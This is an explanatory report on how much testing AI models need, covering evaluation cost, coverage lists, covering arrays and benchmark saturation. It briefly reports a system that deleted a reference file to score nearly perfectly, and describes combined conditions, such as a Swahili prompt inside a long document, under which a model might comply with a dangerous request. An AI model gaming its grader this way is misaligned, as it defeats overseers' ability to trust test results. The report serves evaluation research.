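# How Much to Test AI Models as Their Capabilities Grow

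## What do evaluation effort and coverage mean?

AI evaluation means testing an AI system to find out what it can do and how it behaves. Developers test their models during training and again before release, and government institutes and independent companies run their own tests. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, who may use it and which safeguards it needs. Early language models only answered questions, so a list of questions with known answers tested them fairly well. Newer models also write and run software, search the web and work on one task for hours, so there is more to test and each test takes longer. How much testing they need depends on the effort put into the tests and the share of the model's abilities that the tests cover.

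### Models, agents and benchmarks

A model here means a large neural network trained to take in text (and often images) and produce text. It reads and writes in tokens, which are word fragments, and developers usually charge for its use by the token. An agent is a model plus software that lets it act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this software "scaffolding". It consists of tools, such as a memory, a web browser or a computer interface, and the code that connects them to the model. The scaffold passes the model's request to a tool, returns the result to the model, and repeats this until the task ends or the budget runs out. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model and the scaffold together, as Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, states. A better scaffold can raise the score without retraining the model.

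A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. An attempt is one run of a model on one task. Evaluators usually make several attempts at each task because outputs vary between runs. Each attempt then needs a grader. Code is fast and cheap, but it can mark down a good answer in an unexpected form. A second model with a scoring guide handles open-ended work better, but it costs more and needs checking against human graders. Human experts set the standard, but they are slow and expensive. What the grader checks also matters. In Anthropic's example, when an agent says it has booked a flight, the grader should check whether the reservation exists in the database.

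### Capability, propensity and elicitation

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, while a propensity evaluation tests how it tends to behave when it has a choice. For example, a capability evaluation might test whether a model can write a convincing lie, and a propensity evaluation might test whether it lies to a user to finish a job sooner. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models under pressure choose to use dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safety propensity, so a model's high score on reasoning tests is little evidence that it will behave safely.

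Capabilities and propensities need different measurements. As a model's capability rises, its chance of success on a task rises and then levels off. With a propensity such as risk aversion, a model can fail by having too much or too little, so *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) gives each test item a lower and an upper bound. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) reports that systems with similar capabilities but different propensities differed predictably in how well they did on tasks. A failed task therefore does not prove a lack of ability, because the model may have been too cautious to try the step that would have worked.

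Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, compute and repeated attempts. An evaluator might reword an ambiguous instruction, have the model reason more before it answers, or switch off the safeguards that make it refuse. Too little elicitation hides abilities that the model has, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of ten governments' evaluation bodies. Too much tuning on the tasks that produce the final score inflates that score, and the guide lists this among the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends tuning on one set of tasks and reporting results on another that nobody has looked at.

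### One evaluation, from hazard to decision

Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, work through an example from cybersecurity. Someone must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system, and experts will read the test results first. The hazard is an insider, a software developer without security training who uses the system to attack their employer, such as a power company. Choosing this hazard makes many tests unnecessary. The insider can already program and knows the target, so the tests can leave out general programming help and outside research on the target. But the insider lacks the skill of moving from one machine to others inside the network, which security people call lateral movement.

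Gekker and colleagues then set the threshold at code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, 10% of the time. They want everyone to agree on the figure at the design stage, because a dispute over what counts as dangerous does far more harm once the results are in.

To complete the example with invented numbers, suppose the evaluator builds 20 simulated networks with ordinary security products, gives the agent ten attempts at each, and uses a script to check afterwards whether the target server still works. If 26 of the 200 attempts succeed, the success rate is 13%, which is above the threshold, so the experts advise against release or ask for stronger safeguards. But if all 26 successes come from three of the networks, the average doesn't help the experts much, and they have to ask how many real power companies have networks like those three.

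The number of attempts matters too. A model that succeeds 10% of the time on a given network has about a 35% chance (0.9^10) of failing ten attempts in a row. An evaluator who built only that network would then see no successes.

### The parts of evaluation effort

The cost of running an evaluation is a product:

running cost = tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token

Besides the running cost, an evaluation requires money to build the tasks, hours from experts who check the work, and calendar days. The running cost is the product of several factors, so modest increases in each can combine into a large increase. The table uses invented prices of $10 per million tokens and $2,000 to build a task.

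| Plan | Tasks | Attempts per task | Tokens per attempt | Running cost | Building cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting plan | 100 | 10 | 1 million | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| Twice the tasks | 200 | 10 | 1 million | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Twice all three | 200 | 20 | 2 million | $80,000 | $400,000 |
| Ten times all three | 1,000 | 100 | 10 million | $10 million | $2 million |

Doubling each of three parts multiplies the running cost by eight, and raising each tenfold multiplies it by a thousand. The building cost grows only with the number of tasks, so it exceeds the running cost in small evaluations but not in large ones.

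Elicitation adds another factor, since each new prompt or scaffold needs its own runs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests, as a starting point, using 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. In the starting plan, where one attempt costs $10, 75 tasks could go to tuning. Testing five variants of the scaffold, with ten attempts at each of those tasks, would cost $37,500. The final run on the other 25 tasks would cost $2,500, so most of the money would go to tuning.

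The $2,000 per task is more than enough for a quiz question but far too little for some hazards. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), one evaluator would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 per flaw, to test realistically whether models can exploit them. Twenty such tasks would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model had run. In a 2025 call for projects on capability evaluation, including new benchmarks, the funder Open Philanthropy expected to make grants of $0.2 million to $5 million, lasting six months to two years.

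Planners most easily forget expert hours. The starting plan produces 1,000 attempts, and at ten minutes each, a person needs about 167 hours to read the records, roughly a month of work. The largest plan in the table produces 100,000 attempts, and nobody will read them all. Evaluators at that scale use other models to scan the records and have people check a sample. Extra calendar time is even harder to get. A thousand attempts can run at the same time, but building, tuning, running and checking mostly have to happen in that order.

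### Coverage needs a list

Coverage is the share of a defined set of capabilities, conditions or combinations that a set of tests exercises. Calculating that share requires knowing what is in the set. A conventional program has a finite number of lines, and its specification has a finite number of requirements. A tester who has run 800 of 1,000 lines can report 80% coverage, and a colleague can check the figure. The program may still contain errors. A general-purpose model has no specification that lists all its abilities, and its developers discover some of them only after training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that no taxonomy of capabilities is widely accepted.

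Before anyone can compute a coverage percentage, they have to choose a list of what to cover. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) uses the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, which names 13 capabilities and 9 propensities relevant to large-scale risks. The researchers used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six well-known benchmarks under those 22 headings, and checked its labels against human labels on a sample of 597 questions. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions addressed the tendency to hallucinate, meaning to state false things as fact, and 31.2% addressed unreliable performance. No questions addressed evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development.

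The coverage of those six benchmarks depends on the list of capabilities used, even though the questions stay the same. Coverage is 100% if the list has only hallucination and reliability, at most 77% (10 of 13) on the Code's list, and zero on a list of the three neglected capabilities. Even the 77% is generous, because a single question is enough to count a capability as covered. Nearly any factual question could pass as a test of hallucination, which probably inflates the study's count for that capability. The study also left out coding and mathematics benchmarks on the grounds that they have little to do with safety. Even allowing for both limitations, these six benchmarks have no questions on the three neglected capabilities.

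Other lists divide capabilities differently. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) bases its list on human cognition. It finds useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (the monitoring of one's own thinking). A cyberattack draws on several of these at once, so the European heading "offensive cyber capabilities" matches no single item on that list. Individual questions can also fall under several headings. *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that one question in a popular knowledge test may require recall, command of language and more than one kind of reasoning. Evaluators can also split a heading almost however they like. Gekker and colleagues observe that finding software flaws could count as one capability or as many, one for each type of flaw.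 Every split lengthens the list and lowers the percentage covered, and counting combinations of capabilities lengthens the list much faster.

The list should also include the test conditions. A model that finds flaws in one programming language may miss them in another, and Gekker and colleagues warn that even code style or a few irrelevant lines can change its success rate. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) proposes that developers audit their tests as a portfolio to see which abilities the tests measure twice and which they miss. It asks for coverage that is explicit and fits the purpose, but not necessarily even. That standard seems sensible. A coverage figure is informative if it comes with its list, and should otherwise carry no weight in a release decision.

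### Ranking models, showing a capability, showing its absence

How much of the list the tests must reach depends on what the evaluator is trying to establish.

Ranking models is the aim that requires the least testing. The tasks must be the right difficulty and graded the same way for every model, but they can leave out most of what the models do and still rank them on the skill in question. Anthropic recommends that early-stage teams checking whether a new version of their agent beats the old one start with only 20 to 50 simple tasks, because early changes tend to have large effects. Detecting smaller differences takes more tasks or harder ones.

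One success can be enough to show that a model has a capability, provided that the success is genuine. Gekker and colleagues mention a system whose score depended on producing output identical to a certain file. It deleted the file, output nothing, and got a nearly perfect score. Evaluators have to rule out such tricks, as well as answers that the model memorised in training or found online. Repeated attempts can help when only one success is needed. A model that succeeds 75% of the time will succeed at least once in three attempts about 98% of the time, but will succeed in all three only 42% of the time. Observing a success takes less effort than building a task on which success is meaningful. Open Philanthropy asked for tests on which a strong result would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm, and expected this to require tasks that take world-class experts days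 or more.

Showing that a capability is absent is much harder, and it matters most when a low score is the reason for releasing a model. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on what a model can do but, with current methods, no upper bounds. Success under any conditions proves the capability, but failure is evidence only about the task, prompt, scaffold, token budget and number of attempts the evaluator used. A user may find a better combination after release. The task may also be broken, which Anthropic notes is the most likely explanation when a leading model fails it in every one of many attempts. No suite can include every task, and Gekker and colleagues leave open how an evaluator could verify that a suite holds enough similar challenges for failure on all of them to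 mean, with high probability, that the model would fail on the rest.

Even when evaluators cannot prove that a model lacks a capability, they can defend the narrower claim that it did not show the capability after a stated amount of effort on a stated list of tasks. Open Philanthropy asks for something similar in its call, which seeks reliable upper bounds on performance "within available budgets". The claim gets stronger as effort and coverage grow, but there is no settled way yet to measure the human part of that effort, the hours spent on prompts and scaffolds.

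Evaluators can spend a limited budget in three broad ways. Fixed benchmark suites give every model the same tasks. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a notice from the US standards agency NIST, describes this approach as unable to meet every aim but useful when time, expertise or money is short. Risk-prioritised testing chooses tests by the size of the possible harm and how much the result could change a decision. Elicitation with large compute budgets gives the model many more tokens and attempts at each task, so a failure is better evidence of a real limit.

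## How many tests would cover capabilities and their combinations?

Conditions can cause a failure in combination even when none of them causes it alone. A model might refuse a dangerous request that is written in Swahili or placed at the end of a long document, but comply when it is both. To count the tests needed to catch such failures, we can describe the conditions as factors, each with a fixed number of values. One factor could be the language of the prompt, with the values English, Hindi and Swahili. Others could be the tools an agent has or a skill the task requires.

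With k factors of v values each, there are v^k full combinations, because each factor multiplies the total by v. A tester can aim lower and try every combination of just t factors. There are C(k,t) = k!/(t!(k−t)!) ways to pick the t factors and v^t ways to set them, which makes C(k,t) × v^t combinations. With three values per factor, the counts are:

| Factors | Full combinations | Pairs (t = 2) | Triples (t = 3) |
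|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 billion | 1,710 | 30,780 |
| 40 | 12 billion billion | 7,020 | 266,760 |

Doubling the number of factors roughly quadruples the number of pairs, multiplies the number of triples by almost nine, and squares the number of full combinations. At $10 per attempt, the invented price used earlier, one attempt at every full combination of 20 factors would cost $35 billion. Testing them all is impractical, so the choice is between covering pairs, triples or somewhat larger groups.

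### Covering arrays

Testing all 1,710 pairs takes far fewer than 1,710 tests, because one test sets all 20 factors at once and therefore contains 190 pairs. A covering array is a compact list of tests in which every combination of t factors' values appears at least once. This one covers all pairs for four factors of three values each:

| Test | Language | Tools | Input length | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
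| 1 | English | none | short | direct |
| 2 | English | browser | medium | role-play |
| 3 | English | code | long | in steps |
| 4 | Hindi | none | medium | in steps |
| 5 | Hindi | browser | long | direct |
| 6 | Hindi | code | short | role-play |
| 7 | Swahili | none | long | role-play |
| 8 | Swahili | browser | short | in steps |
| 9 | Swahili | code | medium | direct |

Four factors with three values each have 81 full combinations and 54 pairs of values. Each test contains six pairs, and the nine tests contain every pair exactly once. No array could cover every pair in fewer tests, because any two factors have nine pairs of values and each test contains only one of them. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (Tzanakis, 2017) says that arrays this efficient are rare, and its own example for four three-valued factors has ten tests.

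The t-way coverage of a set of tests is the share of all combinations of t factors' values that appear in at least one test. The nine tests have 100% 2-way coverage, but they contain only 36 of the 108 triples, so their 3-way coverage is 33%. Suppose the model misbehaves only when the prompt is in Swahili, the input is long and the agent has a browser. Tests 5, 7 and 8 each contain two of those conditions, but no test contains all three, so the model passes all nine.

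The size of a covering array grows slowly with the number of factors. If a tester sets 20 three-valued factors at random, each test has a 1/9 chance of including a given pair of values. After N tests, an average of 1,710 × (8/9)^N of the 1,710 possible pairs are still missing. This average drops below one at N = 64, and since the number missing is always a whole number, at least one set of 64 tests must cover every pair. The same calculation gives 76 tests for 40 factors. That is only twelve more tests for about four times as many pairs, because each test covers, on average, a ninth of the pairs still missing. For triples, 274 tests suffice with 20 factors and 332 with 40.

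NIST gives the size of a covering array as proportional to v^t × log k, so for fixed t and v, each doubling of the number of factors, k, adds roughly the same number of tests. NIST has produced test sets for more than 2,000 factors, but it advises keeping each factor to fewer than about ten values because v^t grows quickly with v.

Good construction methods need far fewer tests than random selection. For 20 factors of ten values each, the random argument gives 981 tests to cover all pairs. One tool needs 180, and the minimum is at least 100. The reduction is larger still with on/off factors. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) lists six tests that cover all pairs of ten on/off factors, which have 1,024 full combinations. It cites the exact rule that N tests can cover up to C(N−1, ⌈N/2⌉) on/off factors, where ⌈N/2⌉ is half of N, rounded up. Twelve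 tests are enough for 462 factors. Finding the smallest set of tests becomes computationally hard once some pairs are impossible, as they often are with agents. For example, an agent without a browser can't read a malicious web page.

### Faults in ordinary software

Using fewer tests in this way works only if failures depend on few factors. There is good evidence that they do in conventional software, much of it from researchers at NIST. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each failure. For example, if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes, that failure has a count of two.

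Researchers compared 329 error reports from a large NASA data system with the findings of earlier studies. One of these studies covered 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States. Testing every pair of conditions would have caught the faults behind 97% of the 109 recalls with enough detail to analyse, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. In an early web browser and a web server, one or two conditions were enough to cause more than 70% of the failures, and none needed more than six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that about 40% of the web server's failures came from a single value, such as an overlong file name.

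Kuhn and colleagues conclude that if no fault in a program needs more than n conditions to trigger it, testing every combination of n factors is as good as testing everything. A program with 20 inputs of ten values each has 10^20 combinations, but about 20,000 tests could cover every combination of values for any four inputs. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls testing all 4-way to 6-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", but notes that such testing can't guarantee finding every defect.

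Later work broadly supports them. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) compared 295,624 test suites for open-source programs and found that the share of combinations a suite covered was a valid predictor of how well it detected faults.

One exception was an early AI system, the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 probe, which reasoned from rules that people wrote. Testing all pairs of inputs found over 80% of the bugs that made its plans wrong or kept it from finding a plan, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interfaces. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that the method may work less well where failures depend on the order of events. This is a serious limitation for testing AI agents, which may take hundreds of steps in an order that no tester chose.

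### Three conditions for AI models

A covering array works for testing an AI model only if the tester knows the factors, failures involve few of them, and one pass per combination is enough.

In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) show why testers need to know which factors matter. They trained a small neural network to read upright handwritten digits, then tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four factors: the digit, whether its shape contains a closed loop, how dark the image was, and its position on a map, learned by another network, that groups similar-looking images. On images rotated by 30 degrees, accuracy was 76% when every pair of an image's factor values had also appeared in the training data, and 51% when at least one pair had not. Coverage of these pairs therefore helped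 predict where the network would fail, but the correlation between coverage and error disappeared when the researchers left out the map. The other three factors were sensible choices, but they hardly changed when an image was rotated. An evaluator of a general-purpose model has to guess the relevant factors from a much longer list.

There is also less reason to expect an AI model's failures to depend on only a few interacting factors. Kacker and Kuhn, in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, attribute this pattern in ordinary software to how programmers write branches, the if-statements that determine which code runs. Few branches check many conditions at once, so few faults need many conditions to trigger them. This explanation doesn't carry over to a neural network, which computes its output from billions of learned numbers rather than through branches someone wrote.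 Its failures may still involve few factors, but we would need experiments on models to show that.

One trial per combination is not enough because, as Cody and colleagues point out, a model's outputs vary between runs. If a combination causes a failure 10% of the time, the chance of missing it in n independent trials is 0.9^n. That chance is 5.2% after 28 trials and 4.7% after 29, so seeing the failure at least once with 95% confidence takes 29 trials. Rarer failures take many more. The 95% applies to each combination separately. If ten combinations each fail 10% of the time, 29 trials of each have only a 62% chance of revealing all ten failures.

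Repetition uses up much of what the covering array saved. Running each of the 64 tests for 20 factors 29 times takes 1,856 attempts per task. An evaluator could need fewer by changing the other factors between repeats, but each pair of factors has nine pairs of values, and 29 trials of each take at least 261 attempts. For the 100 tasks in the starting plan, at $10 per attempt, this would cost between $261,000 and $1.86 million, compared with $10,000 for the plan itself. Large developers could afford that, but the tests would cover only pairs, and only for the 20 factors that someone thought to list.

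NIST still sees a use for the method because counting the lines of code that tests run doesn't work for many AI components. Coverage of the inputs may therefore be the only way to judge whether testing was adequate. I would accept it as a way to find gaps in a test plan, but it is much weaker evidence that a model has no dangerous failures.

### Experiments on combined conditions

Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, measured how many failures appear only when distortions are combined. They gave four models 1,500 questions about photographs. They distorted the photographs in five ways, such as blur and extra noise, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors and odd spacing, each at four strengths. That gave 40 single distortions and 400 pairs of one photograph distortion and one question distortion. Including the clean versions, the models produced 2.6 million answers.

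Qwen2.5-VL, a Chinese open-weight model, answered 540 questions correctly in the clean version and under all 40 single distortions, but it failed 155 of them, or 29%, under at least one joint distortion. For the newer Qwen3-VL, the share was 26%. The average failure rate hides this almost completely, because Qwen2.5-VL failed only 1,111 of the 216,000 joint tests on those 540 questions, or about 0.5%.

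In one case, the model correctly answered "Black" when the photograph was slightly blurred or the question contained a few wrong characters, but answered "Brown" when both distortions were present. It had passed all 25 tests that combined two distortions at full strength, so running only those tests would have missed the failure. Among the questions each model answered correctly in those 25 tests and in every single-distortion test, Qwen2.5-VL still failed 14% under some other combination, and Qwen3-VL failed 11%.

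Randomness explains little of this, because the models always chose their most likely next token, and about 90% of the two Qwen models' failures recurred when Wan and Wang reran them. They also checked 71 failures by hand and confirmed 57 after settling disputes over synonyms and wording.

They then tried covering arrays, using four factors: the type and strength of the image distortion, and the type and strength of the text distortion. An array of 25 tests covered every pair of values. On average, such arrays found 53% of the affected questions for Qwen2.5-VL and 57% for Qwen3-VL. That was better than choosing 25 tests at random, which would have found about 43%, but worse than starting with the strongest distortions, which found 65% to 68%, or using an order learned from other models' failures, which found about 80%. Many failures required a particular combination of all four factors, while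 the array guaranteed only combinations of two.

The coverage figure also depends on how the tester divides the factors. With four factors, the same 25 tests have 100% 2-way coverage. If the tester instead treats "image distortion" and "text distortion" as two factors with 20 values each, the tests cover 6% of the 400 pairs. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only the 100% would be badly misled.

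The four models have between 2.7 and 8 billion parameters (the learned numbers in the network), far fewer than today's leading models. The shares could be quite different in larger models. The study shows that passing every single-condition test can leave a large share of questions vulnerable, at least in models of this size.

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) reached a more encouraging result by predicting the outcomes of combined tests instead of running them all. Suppose a model's accuracy is 90% under one distortion, 80% under another and 70% under a third. If the distortions act independently, accuracy under all three should be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%. Often they don't, so the method runs every test with one or two distortions and trains a small statistical model on the results to estimate the rest.

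Three distortions at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 216 tests. TestifAI runs 91 of them: one with no distortion, 15 with one and 75 with two. It infers the other 125. On four image tasks and one language task, Arif and colleagues report an aggregate error below 7%, with 60% to 80% fewer runs of the model under test. Errors were larger, up to 11 percentage points, where all three distortions were strong. The reduction in runs grows with the number of distortions. Four distortions give 1,296 tests, of which only 171 have two distortions or fewer, and the predictions were about as accurate as with three.

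Arif and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs experts to name the distortions and their levels, and that its estimates can be wrong when three or more distortions interact in a way that tests of pairs don't reveal. They suggest running a modest number of three-way tests where a tester suspects such an interaction.

The two studies' findings are compatible. TestifAI predicts the share of inputs that a model gets right, which is an average, and averages tend to change smoothly as conditions get worse. The failures in M3-Test made up about 0.5% of the joint tests, so an estimate that can be off by several percentage points would not have revealed them. Predicting from pairs therefore seems to work well for learning how a model's accuracy declines but poorly for finding the specific request on which it fails.

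### Many skills or few dimensions?

The factors so far have been mostly test conditions. Capabilities can combine too, and researchers disagree about how large that space really is.

Arora and Goyal argue in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) that larger models can combine more skills. They assume that understanding a piece of text takes a random handful of skills from a long list, and that a model which predicts text better also applies those skills better. They use the known relation between a model's scale and its prediction error to derive that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. This is roughly because making a model and its training data ten times larger halves the avoidable part of its error. If a model's chance of failing at each skill falls from 10% to 5%, it can handle a text that needs two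 skills about as reliably as it used to handle a text that needs one. Each tenfold increase in scale therefore doubles the number of skills the model can combine.

That would make testing every combination much harder. A list of 1,000 skills contains about 500,000 pairs and 41 billion groups of four, so a model that moved from combining two skills to combining four would be capable of some 83,000 times as many combinations. Training data can't contain them all, and Arora and Goyal conclude that a model competent at even 10% of such combinations must have learned some that it never saw in training. Their theory simplifies language, and the doubling is a rough rule.

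Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test called *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each prompt, they drew a few skills and a topic at random and asked the model for a short text on the topic that used all the skills. With five skills there are about 7.9 billion possible prompts. Most of the models they tried struggled with even three skills, but GPT-4, the strongest, did reasonably well with five. They estimate that at least a third of its correct five-skill answers combined skills and topics in ways that did not appear in its training data.

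A few hundred runs were enough to score a model. With 300 random prompts, the average success rate is accurate to within about six percentage points, however many prompts exist. But 300 prompts cover almost none of the 7.9 billion, so they do little to rule out a particular combination.

Models' capabilities may vary along only a few dimensions, because their scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) compared many public models on standard benchmarks and found that three underlying dimensions accounted for nearly all the variation between them. The largest looked like general ability. A model that is good at mathematics is usually also good at coding and at answering factual questions. If this holds generally, a handful of well-chosen tests would be enough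 to place a model on those dimensions and predict its other scores.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, goes further and gives each model a single capability number. It gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as models improve. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))), an S-shaped curve. With a slope of 1, a model of capability 2 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 12% on one of difficulty 4. A computer adjusts all these numbers together until the expected scores are as close as possible to the known ones, and then rescales the numbers. Because different benchmarks have been run on some of the same models, the index can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

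I think the correlation is real and useful, because one number couldn't predict so many scores if capabilities were unrelated. But it partly reflects the choice of models. A sample that ranges from very weak to very strong models will show high correlations between almost any two skills, just as height correlates with vocabulary among children of different ages. Among models of similar strength, the differences between skills matter more.

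Even when a general score correlates very highly with performance on combinations of skills, a model can be dangerously better at a few combinations than its score predicts. Suppose the correlation is 0.95 for each of 1,710 combinations. The typical prediction error is then √(1 − 0.95²), or 31% of the standard deviation across models. If the errors follow a bell curve, a model will exceed the prediction by at least three times that error on about two of the 1,710 combinations. On those two, a model of average general ability would perform like one in the top sixth. The evaluator would not know which two, and one of them might be the ability to plan an attack.

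Averaging also hides exceptions within a benchmark. If five of its 1,000 questions test a dangerous skill, a model that goes from failing all five to answering them all correctly would gain only half a percentage point overall. The benchmark's scores would still correlate just as strongly with scores on other benchmarks.

Training can create larger exceptions than a bell curve would predict. Yu and colleagues found several models that ranked above Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard but did worse than it at combining skills. They suspected that the developers had trained those models on material resembling the leaderboard's tests. A developer who trained a model heavily on biology or hacking could produce the opposite exception, a model much more dangerous than its general score suggests. Evaluators can use a general score to judge when a dangerous capability has become likely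 enough to search for, but a low score doesn't rule one out.

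## What can fixed benchmark suites still show as models improve?

A fixed benchmark suite gives every model the same tasks and counts failures as well as successes. Single demonstrations usually omit the failures. By the summer of 2026, AI systems had solved several open problems in mathematics, but a list of solved problems doesn't show how often the systems fail. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, was designed to measure that. Bloom chose 68 of 652 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Each of five AI systems had $300 per problem to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check a proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%.

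Once the tasks and the grader exist, testing another model costs little more than the computing. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an estimate that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a suite that cost $13,000 to run on last year's best model should cost about $1,000 to run on an equally capable model today. But a developer testing a new leading model still pays that model's price.

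Models' scores on the same tasks may not be comparable, because scores also depend on the scaffold. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of abstract puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard scaffold of the foundation that runs the test and 99.9% with a different one, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). Either score could mislead a reader who doesn't know which scaffold produced it.

### How suites age

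A benchmark is saturated when models score so high that it no longer tells them apart. FrontierMath Tier 4 was saturated within 14 months. Epoch AI released it in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems. Professors and postdocs wrote most of them, typically by doing a few weeks of research and condensing the result into one question whose answer a computer could check. The best score at launch was about 5%, and Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Astra also solved the only problem that no model had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the test saturated.

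The S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index explains why high scores stop separating models. Take a test of 40 equally hard problems with a slope of 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should solve 20 of them on average, and a model two points more capable should solve about 35. But for a model already four points above the difficulty, the same two-point improvement should raise the average score only from 39.3 to 39.9.

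Small suites separate models poorly even in the middle of the score range. When GPT-5 Pro set the Tier 4 record of 13%, it led the next model by one problem, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes was not a statistically significant lead.

Other researchers built *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) because leading models were scoring above 90% on popular tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. They intended it to be the last closed-ended academic test of its kind, with 2,500 questions that require graduate-level or very specialised knowledge. The best model scored 8% in early 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. The exam can still be used to rank models, but some of the questions that Claude Fable 5.2 missed may have wrong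 official answers.

FrontierMath had many such questions. OpenAI noticed more errors than expected, so Epoch AI had two language models flag suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to check them. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the revision addressed small but critical errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43. If the old version had marked correct solutions to all 19 as wrong, a perfect model would have scored 62%. Scores rose across the board after the revision, but the ranking of models hardly changed. Errors like these therefore weaken a claim that models can't do something more than they weaken a claim that one model is better than another.

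Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* also records that the token budget went up tenfold in November 2025 because models increasingly ran out of tokens. Epoch AI reran only a selection of recent models under the new rules. The rise from 5% to 97.6% therefore reflects corrected problems and a larger token budget as well as better models. The corrections can't explain most of the rise, because even if the best model at launch had correctly solved all 12 corrected problems, its score on the revised set would have been about a third.

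Replacing one version of a suite with another can also stretch the scale. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had scored on two versions of its test. A doubling on the old version corresponded to growth by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.6. Joining the two sets of scores into one trend without adjusting them would therefore misstate the pace of progress. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10% stretch would take about 31 models scored on both versions.

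Leaked test questions are a harder problem to fix. The questions and paraphrases of them end up in training data, and researchers who test a model through its maker's website give the maker the questions. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites a review of 255 studies that found researchers had exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to ChatGPT within a year.

Epoch AI keeps most of FrontierMath private, but OpenAI funded the benchmark and has the solutions to some of its problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* checks whether this access raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score. On Tier 4, the model solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI didn't have. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant. This is only mild reassurance,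 because Epoch AI had withheld solutions to just 53 of the easier problems, so a leak would have to raise the score by about 15 points to be distinguishable from chance.

Developers can also train for a test without seeing its questions. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that any task precise enough for a benchmark can also be optimised for, and that training tasks increasingly resemble benchmark tasks. A model can then do well on the hidden questions and still be much worse at the messier work they are meant to represent.

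A suite also reflects what its designers could imagine when they wrote it. A FrontierMath answer is a short Python function that returns a value such as a whole number. A model gets the same credit whether it can write a complete proof or finds the value by a numerical shortcut. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier models had looked for such shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to Pantone's own. Testing proofs required a new benchmark, on which Astra scored 3%.

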